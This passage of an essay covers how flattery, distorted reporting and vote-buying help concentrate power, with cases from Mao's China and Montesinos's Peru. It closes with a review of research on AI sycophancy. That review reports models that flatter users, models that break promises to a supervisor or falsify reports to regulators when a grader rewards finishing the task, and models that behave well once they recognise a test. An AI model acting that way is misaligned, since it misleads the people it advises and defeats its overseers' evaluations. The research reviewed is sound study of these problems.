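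Prendergast's theory predicts that a rational superior will discount such claims. Mao's government did discount them, but by far too little. In November 1958, the vice premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that, after allowing for exaggeration, the harvest would be 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. The government believed it had a surplus, so in 1959 it cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth and exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

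To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain moved between provinces, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. Using data from 1954 to 1966 and four measures of famine severity, they found that the worst-hit provinces were selling more grain back to villages by 1959. Beijing didn't start taking less grain from those provinces until 1961, after more than ten million people had died in 1960. It had adjusted transfers promptly after floods in 1954 and 1956, so the system could respond when Beijing knew what was happening.

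The inference depends on the assumption that Mao would have acted if he had known. Fan and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that peasants were his power base and that he eventually reversed his policies, but these are arguments about his motives, which grain statistics can't settle. A few reports of shortages did reach Beijing in 1959. The central authorities told local officials to solve the problem, and some months later the officials replied that they had. The data show more clearly that provincial leaders knew of a disaster they had strong reasons to hide.

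China's leaders had almost no independent way left to check what officials told them. The state had shut the grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the inflated "sputnik" harvest claims, and local officials staged the tours of visiting leaders. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local bosses but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later. When Mao finally became suspicious in late 1960, he sent his bodyguards to their home villages to see for themselves. Liu Shaoqi, the number-two leader, understood how bad the famine was only after a long stay in his home area.

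Some of the people who passed on false figures may have half believed them. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who prefer not to think about a bad future, and finds that denial is contagious when it harms others. If my colleagues' denial makes the disaster worse, the truth becomes more painful for me to face, and I am more likely to deny it too. Punishing lying won't do much to deter officials who have persuaded themselves that the figures are true.

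### Why an insecure ruler prefers mediocre advisers

An insecure ruler may not want to solve the problem by hiring better people. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) explains why, and they restate the argument in *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024). A ruler needs an adviser, or vizier, who can tell real threats from empty ones. But an adviser competent enough to recognise a serious challenger can also tell when the ruler is likely to lose, which is when the adviser gains by changing sides.

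Suppose, for example, that three in ten challengers are strong enough to win if the adviser helps them. Betrayal is worth 100 to him if the challenger wins and −100 if the challenger loses, while loyal service is worth 20. An adviser who can't tell strong challengers from weak ones expects betrayal to bring him 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100, or −40, so he stays loyal. An adviser who judges challengers correctly 90 percent of the time will be right about 79 percent of the time when he thinks one is strong. Betraying the leader for that challenger is then worth about 59 to him, so he changes sides because loyalty is worth only 20.

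With these numbers, the ruler can count on loyalty only from an adviser who judges correctly less than about 78 percent of the time. If only one challenger in twenty were strong, most of the threats that even the better adviser saw would be false alarms, so he would stay loyal. A secure ruler can therefore appoint capable advisers safely, while an insecure ruler, who needs good advice most, has the strongest reason to avoid people who can give it. Threats and rewards only partly solve this problem, because the ruler has to survive to punish a traitor, and the adviser has to trust him to deliver the reward he promised.

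Egorov and Sonin conclude that such a ruler ends up in an information bubble of his own choosing. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of them called the model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts. In the model, the adviser helps somebody else to power, but the political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a version in which the adviser can try to seize power himself in a coup.

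Most of the evidence that Egorov and Sonin collect comes from China. The famine weakened Mao, and he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 partly to remove Liu Shaoqi. Bai and Zhou found that mediocre people replaced the most competent members of the elite during it. Mattingly examined 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that when the regime worried more about domestic threats than foreign ones, it favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience. However, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim argue that after Mao the party largely avoided this problem by rotating officials between jobs and promoting from within. Shih, Adolph and Liu still found that connections mattered a great deal in promotions at the very top.

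An elected leader who loses office usually keeps her freedom and her property, so she has less reason to choose loyal officials over competent ones. That incentive grows if she comes to fear prosecution, or if her supporters start to treat every defeat as a betrayal.

### How flattery helps a takeover

Sycophancy can help a plotter to overthrow a leader, and it can also help a leader to overthrow the constitution.

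Warning a leader of a plot is about the most dangerous way to bring him bad news. The official who does it has to accuse a colleague, often one the leader likes, and may never be able to prove the charge. If the plotter flatters well, the leader trusts him, and other officials who know this hesitate to accuse him. The same reluctance to bring bad news keeps leaders from learning of their own errors. Egorov and Sonin cite Leopoldo Galtieri, who seized the Falkland Islands, Saddam Hussein, who annexed Kuwait, and Nicolae Ceauşescu, who called the rally that turned against him. Each badly misjudged his position, and each decision began a chain of events that ended his regime.

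Flattery is an unreliable safeguard against dictators, even if it helped bring down the dictators in those cases. Mao remained powerful enough after the famine to purge his critics, and a misinformed ruler can do enormous harm before he falls.

For a constitutional government, the greater danger of sycophancy is probably that it changes who holds important posts. A president who attempts a self-coup needs many people to carry out unlawful orders, so the defections that Chin and Wright describe matter a great deal. Suppose the plan needs ten commanders and any one of them can stop it by refusing. If each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, all ten obey about 11 percent of the time. If years of promoting agreeable officers have cut that chance to 5 percent, all ten obey about 60 percent of the time. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a leader who likes to hear agreement and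 promotes accordingly will gradually remove the people who would have said no.

### Could AI repair the flow of information?

An AI system has no career to protect, and it can process far more raw information than any inspector. If Mao's government could have estimated harvests from satellite images, Shandong's leaders could hardly have reported four times their real output. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, attributes the boldest version of this idea to the historian Yuval Harari. Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could turn a dictator's desire to concentrate all information in one place from a handicap into a decisive advantage.

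How much an AI system can help depends largely on where it gets its data. One that examines the fields directly resembles the independent inspector, while one that summarises ministry reports resembles the inspector who relies on the second layer's files. Greater intelligence may help the second kind spot inconsistencies, but it can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. Farrell, with Abe Newman and Jeremy Wallace, had argued that officials will keep manipulating any figures that affect their careers, though he admits that this claim was plausible but untested.

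The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that citizens who live under repression also hide what they think, which leaves less useful information in the data on which the regime trains its AI. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. The AI's accuracy at censorship fell as repression increased, and it did worst during political crises, when people began to say things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter to the training data improved accuracy significantly, while more censored posts hardly helped.

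The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same problem and adds that users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and other coded language to avoid detection. Missing a threat can be worse than an obvious failure. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that this can give a regime a false sense of stability while its opponents organise unnoticed.

Yang's study concerns social media posts, but extending it to officials' reports seems reasonable, since a deputy minister who censors himself also removes information from the record. The Twitter result points the other way as well, because general-purpose language models now train on much of the uncensored internet, and a regime that uses one starts with some of the outside knowledge that Yang's model lacked. The model would still know little about what people inside the government currently think. Censored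 material can also affect the output of AI systems built in democracies, as Yang and a co-author point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*.

AI can also strengthen a regime that understands its people poorly. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* reports research by Martin Beraja and colleagues. They found that unrest led local authorities in China to buy more facial-recognition AI, which helped suppress dissent. This fits with Yang's result, because people can disguise their opinions more easily than their faces, so AI should be better at identifying who attended a protest than at estimating how many others sympathised with it.

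Even a ruler who could get accurate information might not want the means of getting it. Egorov and Sonin argue that if independent sources such as a free press inform him, they also inform citizens, who may learn that he is corrupt and that others want him gone. But if he controls the sources, he can't rely on what they tell him. If he uses secret services or digital surveillance instead, he has to share power with whoever runs them. With an AI adviser, he would have to share power with its operators. Earlier work by Egorov, Sonin and Sergei Guriev found that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom, apparently because a rich ruler has less need for accurate information. Large revenues from AI might have the same effect.

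A leader can also treat an honest AI system much as she treats an honest official. If its objections annoy her, she may suspect that its developers favour her opponents and ask for a more agreeable version. Many AI models already flatter their users to some degree, and a supplier that wants to keep a government contract has a commercial reason to comply.

If accurate reports reach only the leader, she will be harder to deceive and harder to overthrow in a plot. Her colleagues will still depend on subordinates who flatter them, and she will know much more about their weaknesses than they know about hers. Better information protects the government as well as the leader only if the legislature, the courts or the auditors can see the same findings, and if officials can safely pass them on.

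## Vote-buying in legislatures, councils and courts

Legislators and judges who receive accurate reports can still sell their votes. For example, if an auditor proves to a parliament that the president is paying for a private militia out of the health budget, the president can still bribe enough members to vote down an inquiry.

### Bribery, patronage and vote trading

Members of legislatures and councils routinely bargain over votes, and much of this is lawful. Bribery means giving someone a private benefit, such as cash or a cancelled debt, in return for an official act, and nearly every country forbids it. Patronage means rewarding supporters with appointments or public spending, for example by making a loyal legislator a junior minister. It is usually lawful when the official has discretion over the appointment, but explicitly offering a post for a particular vote may count as bribery.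 In vote trading, two members each support something the other wants. Legislatures could hardly work without it, but judges may not do it, because the parties to each case have a right to have it decided on its merits.

Even lawful trades can do harm. Suppose a town council has three members, one for each ward, and two of them each want a project that would benefit their own ward and cost each of the other wards 3. Either project would lose by two votes to one, but if the two members trade votes, both pass. If each project is worth 10 to its own ward, those two wards gain 7 each, the third loses 6, and the town gains 8 overall. If each is worth only 5, the two wards gain 2 each, the third still loses 6, and the town loses 2 overall. Scholars have long disagreed about which case is typical. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) recounts that some approved of vote trading because it lets people express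 how strongly they feel, while others worried about the harm to everyone outside the deal.

The legality of buying votes only partly indicates how much it raises the risk of a takeover. A leader who lawfully gives paid posts to a third of the legislature may control more votes than one who bribes two members. The risk also depends on what the vote decides. If council members trade votes to get a bridge approved, the next council can stop building it, but after a trade that abolishes a term limit, there may be no fair election in which to reverse the decision.

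### Why a larger majority can be cheaper

A buyer often faces an opponent who will try to buy the votes back. In *Buying Supermajorities* (1996), Groseclose and Snyder modelled a contest in which the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winning majority. They showed that the first buyer may save money by paying for more votes than it needs.

Suppose a buyer needs five votes on a council of nine members who don't care about the outcome and will sell to the higher bidder. The opponent has 10 to spend and can win over any unpaid member for next to nothing. If the buyer pays exactly five members, the opponent can spend the whole 10 on winning back one of them, so the buyer has to pay all five 10 each, or 50 in total. If the buyer pays seven, the opponent has to win back three and can offer them only 3.33 each, so the buyer can pay 3.33 each, or about 23.3 in total. If the buyer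 pays all nine, the opponent has to win back five and can offer them only 2 each, so the buyer can pay 2 each, or 18 in total.

| Members the buyer pays | Members the opponent must win back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.50 | 20 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 18 |

A buyer who pays m members must spend 10m/(m − 4) in total. Each extra member adds a payment but makes every payment smaller, and in this example the total always falls. A lopsided vote is therefore poor evidence that nobody bought it.

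The opponent's money provides most of the protection. The buyer has to spend at least 1.8 for every 1 the opponent could spend, and if the opponent had nothing, all nine votes would cost almost nothing. A higher threshold for passing the measure also helps. If it needed seven of the nine votes, the cheapest purchase would cost 30 instead of 18. But a high threshold for removing a leader makes it cheaper for her to stay in power, as in selectorate theory. If removal took seven votes, the council's leader could protect herself for about 12.9 instead of 18.

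Real members have opinions, which affect their price. Snyder's *On Buying Legislatures* (1991) found that a buyer who can offer different members different amounts will pay the most to those who are slightly opposed. Firm supporters will vote the buyer's way for nothing, and firm opponents cost too much. Groseclose and Snyder's *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) added an assumption to repair one of their general propositions, but the arithmetic for nine indifferent members doesn't depend on it.

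### A promise that can cost almost nothing

The main result of Dal Bó's 2007 model is that a buyer with no rival bidder can sometimes win a vote almost for free, even if every member opposes the proposal. He illustrates it with a developer who offers a very low price for a green space that three neighbours own together, and plans to cover it with houses. The sale needs two of the three votes and would leave each neighbour worse off by, say, 100.

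The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus another 100 if his vote turns out to be pivotal, which means that the sale would have failed without it. Each neighbour then faces these outcomes:

| How the other two vote | If he votes no | If he votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | +0.01 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | +0.01 (he loses 100 but receives 100.01) |
| Both yes | −100 | −99.99 |

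He is a penny better off voting yes whatever the others do, and the same is true of his neighbours, so all three vote yes. No vote is then pivotal, because the sale would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had voted no. The developer keeps her promise by paying three pennies, and the neighbours lose 300 between them.

If one neighbour had owned the land alone, she would have had to pay him at least 100. So a committee can be cheaper to corrupt than a single person, although one reason for giving decisions to committees is to make corruption harder. Dal Bó shows that the method works on a committee of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help the neighbours, because each would still gain a penny by breaking the agreement.

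The developer has to know how each person voted. From a 2–1 result, she could tell that two votes were pivotal, but not whose. If the votes are secret, she can pay people only according to the overall result, and to be sure of winning she has to offer two neighbours about 100 each. Her cost rises from three pennies to about 200, which is one argument for secret ballots. She would also have to pay about 200 if votes were public but she could promise only a flat sum for each yes.

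Public voting can also protect a committee by making members answer for their votes. Suppose each neighbour's friends would blame him for voting yes, whatever the result, and he would pay 20 to avoid this. The developer would then have to pay each of them 20, so the sale would cost her 60. A legislator whose voters punish her for a bad vote is in the same position, provided they find out about it and can still remove her.

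The method fails in several other situations:

- **Unanimity.** If all three must agree, every yes vote is pivotal, and the developer has to pay everyone in full.
- **Binding agreements.** Members can agree to fine anyone who votes yes, or join a party that punishes people who sell their votes. A party offers little protection if its leader is the buyer.
- **Rival buyers.** A second bidder ends the free purchase. But if it costs something to enter the contest, the rival may stay out.
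- **A right to change the rule.** Capture is no longer free if members can vote secretly to require unanimity before they decide on the proposal. The protection is greatest when any one member can demand the change, although this gives every member a veto.

Members also have to believe the promise. If only two neighbours voted yes, the developer would owe them 200, and Dal Bó assumes she would pay. This assumption is plausible for a company that expects to deal with many councils over the years. A politician who plans to close the courts once he wins the vote is harder to trust, since nobody could then make him pay.

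A buyer may not need such an elaborate promise if members already expect to lose. In the model in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), the cheapest strategy is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because he thinks the proposal will pass whatever he does. In this model, a committee is more expensive to buy when it requires a large majority and has diverse members, and cheaper when it is larger or its members vote openly or one after another. Adding seats to a council is therefore not much of a safeguard by itself.

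The economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spend so little on American politics when government policies are worth so much. Cheap votes could be part of the reason. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue instead that campaign contributions are mainly a way of taking part in politics, like volunteering, and not a way of buying policies. If they are right, the small sums don't show that votes are cheap. Records of bribes would be better evidence, and Peru has an unusually complete set.

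### What Vladimiro Montesinos paid in Peru

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990, and two years later he closed Congress and suspended the constitution in a self-coup. Elections resumed in 1995, but his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, systematically bribed the people who were supposed to check the government. He demanded receipts, had people sign contracts and filmed himself handing over the cash. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records, testimony and press reports to reconstruct his payments from 1998 to 2000. Montesinos's main goal in those years was a third term for Fujimori, which the constitution did not allow.

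| Who received the money | Typical monthly payment | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges (a rough estimate) |
| Owners of the three main private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to join it and five more to stay in their own parties as informants. The party then had two votes to spare, so no single defector could threaten to bring down the majority, which fits Groseclose and Snyder's reasoning. Many of these legislators received more than twice their official salary, and Montesinos seems to have let them keep some profit so that they would go on dealing with him. Even so, the majority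 was cheap compared with the $8 million to $9 million a month that, according to his bookkeeper, was flowing into the intelligence service in 2000.

Montesinos also needed only some of the judges. By 1997, 73 percent of Peru's judges held provisional posts, and the government could dismiss them. He could steer some sensitive cases to friendly judges in the lower courts, and in the Supreme Court he needed only three votes out of five. In the armed forces he relied on patronage. He controlled promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

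No court would have enforced these bargains, so Montesinos had to give people other reasons to keep them. He usually paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke a promise lost the later payments. Either side could also incriminate the other, and his tapes proved that the recipient had taken the money. One television channel had to give him a letter of credit each month for the same amount as its bribe. He destroyed each letter after the channel had done what he wanted.

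Television owners cost much more to bribe than legislators, partly because they were richer. But their channels were heavily in debt, so McMillan and Zoido look for further reasons. Montesinos needed only 17 of the 69 opposition members, and if one asked for too much he could try another. He needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him, so each owner could hold out for a large sum. Television also mattered more to him because millions of viewers could learn from it what the government had done and know that the others had heard it too, and people are more willing to protest when they expect others to join them.

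McMillan and Zoido conclude from the prices Montesinos paid that television was the strongest check on the government. The prices alone can't show this, because they also reflect how easily he could replace a seller. A legislator's vote could be cheap even if control of Congress was extremely valuable to Montesinos. How the regime fell is better evidence for their conclusion.

Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape that showed him paying $15,000 to an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri. Two other opposition congressmen obtained it, and one showed it at a press conference on 14 September 2000. Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, was the one private television channel Montesinos hadn't bribed. It played the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets so that non-subscribers could watch. The other channels then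 broadcast it too, despite Montesinos's threats. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, only months after winning his third term.

Exposure doesn't always force a leader out. Around the same time, an opposition politician in Ukraine released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to manipulate a presidential election. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out. McMillan and Zoido point out that Fujimori was already weak, because the economy had slowed and the blatant rigging of the 2000 election had united his opponents. Film of a man taking cash is also harder to deny than a newspaper report.

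### What AI could change about the bargain

Montesinos did all this without AI. How AI would change a scheme like his is mostly conjecture, but his records show which parts took the most work.

One task in buying votes was finding the members who mattered. Montesinos tapped the telephones of enemies and allies and watched live pictures from hidden cameras in Congress and the courts. An AI system could search voting records, speeches and financial disclosures for members who are slightly opposed to a measure and short of money. In a small parliament, the search might add little to what an experienced party manager already knows. It would be more useful to someone trying to influence dozens of councils and courts at once. A defender could run the same search on public records to find the members who most need protection.

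Negotiation also took time. Montesinos haggled in person, and his talks with one congresswoman lasted about three weeks. AI agents could conduct many talks at once and explain complicated offers, including promises that depend on whether a vote is pivotal. But every approach creates a possible witness. If each member has a 5 percent chance of reporting the offer, a buyer who approaches 17 members has about a 42 percent chance of not being reported. If he approaches all 69 opposition members because negotiating takes so little effort, his chance falls to about 3 percent.

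AI might also do the work of accomplices, which would reduce the risk that one of them exposes the vote-buyer. Montesinos fell because his bookkeeper took a tape, and he would not have needed her if software had kept his accounts. But software also leaves records, which investigators may be able to recover.

Checking that bribed people keep their promises is the part of bribery that AI could most easily take over. Montesinos said that he monitored the news around the clock, measuring how much time each channel gave to each subject and whether the coverage was favourable. Software can already do this by transcribing and classifying broadcasts. A legislator's public vote is easy to check without AI, but AI could help a buyer tell whether she is quietly weakening a bill in committee, which is harder to detect.

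Enforcing a promise is a separate problem. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI systems might one day enforce deals permanently, though she wasn't sure the technology would allow it. If a buyer and a legislator both trusted such a system to release the money after the vote, they wouldn't need to trust each other. Honest members could also use it to protect themselves. Dal Bó's neighbours fail to do this because they can't bind one another to vote no, and the system would enforce that agreement.

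A buyer might also use access to AI as a bribe. A president could give cooperative legislators a much better system for drafting laws and running campaigns than their colleagues have. She could withdraw it at any time, which would keep them obedient, as monthly instalments do. The system might also show her what they were working on. Montesinos once offered a television channel a team of intelligence agents to serve as its "investigative unit", which would have been both a bribe and a means of surveillance. Nobody could use access as a reward if every legislator and judge already had an equally good system, and Hadshar favours making sure that the legislature and the courts have access to the most advanced AI.

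### Favours written into AI systems

Politicians could also offer favours through the instructions that govern AI systems. Developers train many systems to follow a written set of principles, sometimes called a constitution, and add a system prompt, standing instructions that the system receives before a user's request. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects governments to fight over both. He said a politician could promise to add a line telling the AI to put a group first, instead of promising that group a subsidy for its favourite industry. He expects these instructions to be a "terrible political football" until people take them as seriously as national constitutions.

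Such a promise would probably be lawful in many cases, since politicians already openly promise benefits to their supporters. It could still do more harm than a subsidy, whose cost appears in the budget. A line in an AI system's instructions might affect thousands of decisions about permits, loans or benefits without anyone adding up the effects. Legislators could also trade such lines, as the two councillors traded projects, until the instructions favoured every group in the deal at the expense of those outside it. This is a prediction, but politicians already fight over the values of AI systems. Duvenaud's example was an American executive order against "woke AI".

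### Buying off people who could resist

Hadshar worries about something broader than buying particular votes. Qureshi's summary of their interview lists several reasons people might fail to stop a small group from taking control, even though almost everyone would lose by it. One is that AI could bring enormous returns to owners of capital, which would make many of today's elite richer and give them less reason to resist. Hadshar also described to 80,000 Hours a future in which candidates win elections by offering voters the most generous handouts while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

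This could happen without anyone bribing the elite. A senator whose shares have risen tenfold may decide not to oppose the company that made her rich, even though she has no agreement with it. If she also thinks that one senator's resistance would make no difference, she is in much the same position as Dal Bó's neighbours, and a modest gain may be enough to keep her from resisting. Hadshar expects that deals among the powerful will be hard to see by default, and that people may struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power.

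This forecast depends on wealthy people believing that they can give up power and keep their money, which they have reason to doubt. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of one of Peru's largest television channels, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe for control of its news. After the channel reported on Montesinos's income, the government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship, so he could no longer legally own the channel. A compliant judge then gave control to the minority shareholders.

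## Tests of AI systems as advisers and officials

The Peruvian government could punish Baruch Ivcher because he had citizenship and a company to lose. An AI system has neither and can't spend a bribe, which is part of the appeal of using one in government. Albania has an AI "minister", Diella, whose job is to handle public procurement. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has said that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. Both examples appear in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how algorithms affect democracy. When the group asked Wildberger's ministry for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

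AI systems used as advisers or officials could reduce rivalry between officials or make it worse. Suppose two ministers disagree about whether to regulate AI companies, and both ask the same system what the evidence shows. If they get the same answer, they have one less thing to fight about, and their aides gain less by telling them what they want to hear. If each gets the answer she prefers, both become more certain and can cite what looks like neutral evidence. A system that holds an office might apply the rules equally to every faction, or it might break them much as a human official would. In both roles, a useful test compares the system with the person who would otherwise do the job.

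### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and then to imitate examples of good answers. After that, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this last stage makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. In a simplified version, every agreeing answer earns the same reward and every correction earns another. Then

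odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βg)

where g is the extra reward for agreeing and β is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards.

Suppose a minister wrongly believes that crime is rising, and before training the model would agree with her 30 percent of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 73 percent of comparisons, the usual method of converting choices into rewards gives agreement a reward advantage, g, of about 1. After training, the model agrees 54 percent of the time if β, the strength of the training, is 1, and 76 percent if β is 2. If it had agreed only 1 percent of the time before training, those figures would be 3 and 7 percent. Flattery rises by more percentage points when the model was unsure before training, as it often will be on the questions that reach a leader.

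The raters are in much the position of Prendergast's manager, who creates yes-men by rewarding reports that match her own estimate. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a model closer to Prendergast's, in which an AI system shades its answers towards what the user already believes. How far it does so depends on how sure the user is, how accurate the system is on the topic, and how accurate the company has advertised it to be. A ministry that tuned its own assistant on officials' ratings would repeat the process with raters who have careers to protect.

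Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop flattery from rising. The penalty wouldn't remove flattery a model had already learned. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of flattery all consisted of good answers for the model to imitate.

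These findings are compatible with the formula, which describes how existing agreement is amplified. But they suggest that a supplier who corrects only the last stage may leave most of the problem unsolved. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the balance could differ in large commercial models that get much more training on rewards.

### How often models side with the user

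*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven AI models with people. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the asker's actions 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 47 percent more often on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models told the poster that they were not at fault 51 percent of the time. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, including deception, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

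The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because it counts only answers that explicitly took a side. The median model did so on 1,432 of the harmful statements, so it openly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set, which is still a bad record for an adviser.

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who used a flattering model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends than those who used a model that didn't flatter. They trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers 9 percent higher, so a leader who tries two assistants may well keep the worse one. Stanford University (2026) describes a later version of the research, with more than 2,400 participants and nearly the same rates of endorsement.

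AI models in 2026 still tend to favour the user's view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The average model flattered about as much as the one in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. They found no sign that flattery was increasing over time. By contrast, *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites recent benchmark results in which the newest models flatter less.

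In the main experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with the AI model. It mostly gave them arguments for their own side, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent had expected the model to drive people apart. A version instructed to flatter much more did not drive people apart either, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

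This is the best evidence so far that an AI adviser could reduce disagreement between rivals. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the facts in the answers and corrected for the flattery. A leader can correct for flattery only if she knows how much her assistant flatters, and infrequent users of AI did converge less. The participants also had no rivals to defeat and no public position to defend. A minister who has already told the cabinet what she thinks may use the same conversation to look for arguments that support her view.

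### Pleasing the grader

Training can influence an AI system much as a career influences an official. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

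Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use one file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

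| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A similar gap appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. On coding style, where neither choice is wrong, the later versions also sided with the grader more overall, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

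The right-hand column should worry anyone who tests AI systems for a government, because an examiner who let the model believe that the grader rewarded honesty would conclude that further training had made it more honest. The rate at which it broke its promise fell from 24 percent to 9 percent. The results also suggest that the person with the most influence over an AI official may be whoever decides how it is scored, even if a minister signs its instructions.

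These models were unreleased versions without safety training, and most of the tests were coding tasks. The researchers also found that models sometimes recognise such conflicts as a test and choose whatever they expect the tester to want. A model that still had the tendency could therefore behave well in tests, which makes it hard to show that safety training has removed it.

### What changes with the name on the request

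In a test similar to the case of the two ministers, AlgorithmWatch asked a chatbot to answer two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, and the other from that of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right one. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said they wanted to acknowledge uncertainties. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and told Merz's office that it favoured caution, with "medium confidence" in both cases.

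Each email also described the politician's own worries about regulation, so the test can't show whether the name or the worries reversed the answer. The distinction hardly matters for a cabinet, because ministers rarely hide their opinions from their assistants. It would matter to someone trying to fix the problem, because names are easier to remove from requests than opinions. AlgorithmWatch didn't measure how often such reversals happen, and some similar changes had no effect.

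In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked models to rate one argument for nuclear power and changed only its supposed source. The argument scored 0.78 when it came from a university's economic institute and 0.58 when it came from the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model marked it down because the foundation was unlikely to make it. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent. If a general's own deputy warns the cabinet that the general's new system already works, the deputy's warning deserves extra weight, but a chatbot with this habit would give it less.

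*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also reports that who supposedly holds a belief can influence a model more than the information the belief conveys, in moral judgments as well as factual questions. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models wrong hints about medical questions, and the models deferred more to hints from people with more apparent expertise. *Social Influence Pressure* cites two studies with conflicting results. In one, an endorsement from a verified source reversed most correct answers, while in the other, presenting the user as an expert had a negligible effect. Neither study tested whether it matters if the person is the model's superior, colleague or client, which is what a ministry would most need to know.

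### AI agents in simulated governments

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave AI agents the offices themselves. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, with its own goals and powers. A separate program passed messages between them and decided what happened next. The agents worked under three invented constitutions:

- The "communist" one had 21 institutions and concentrated power in a party leadership and a planning agency.
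- The "socialist" one had 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and an electoral commission.
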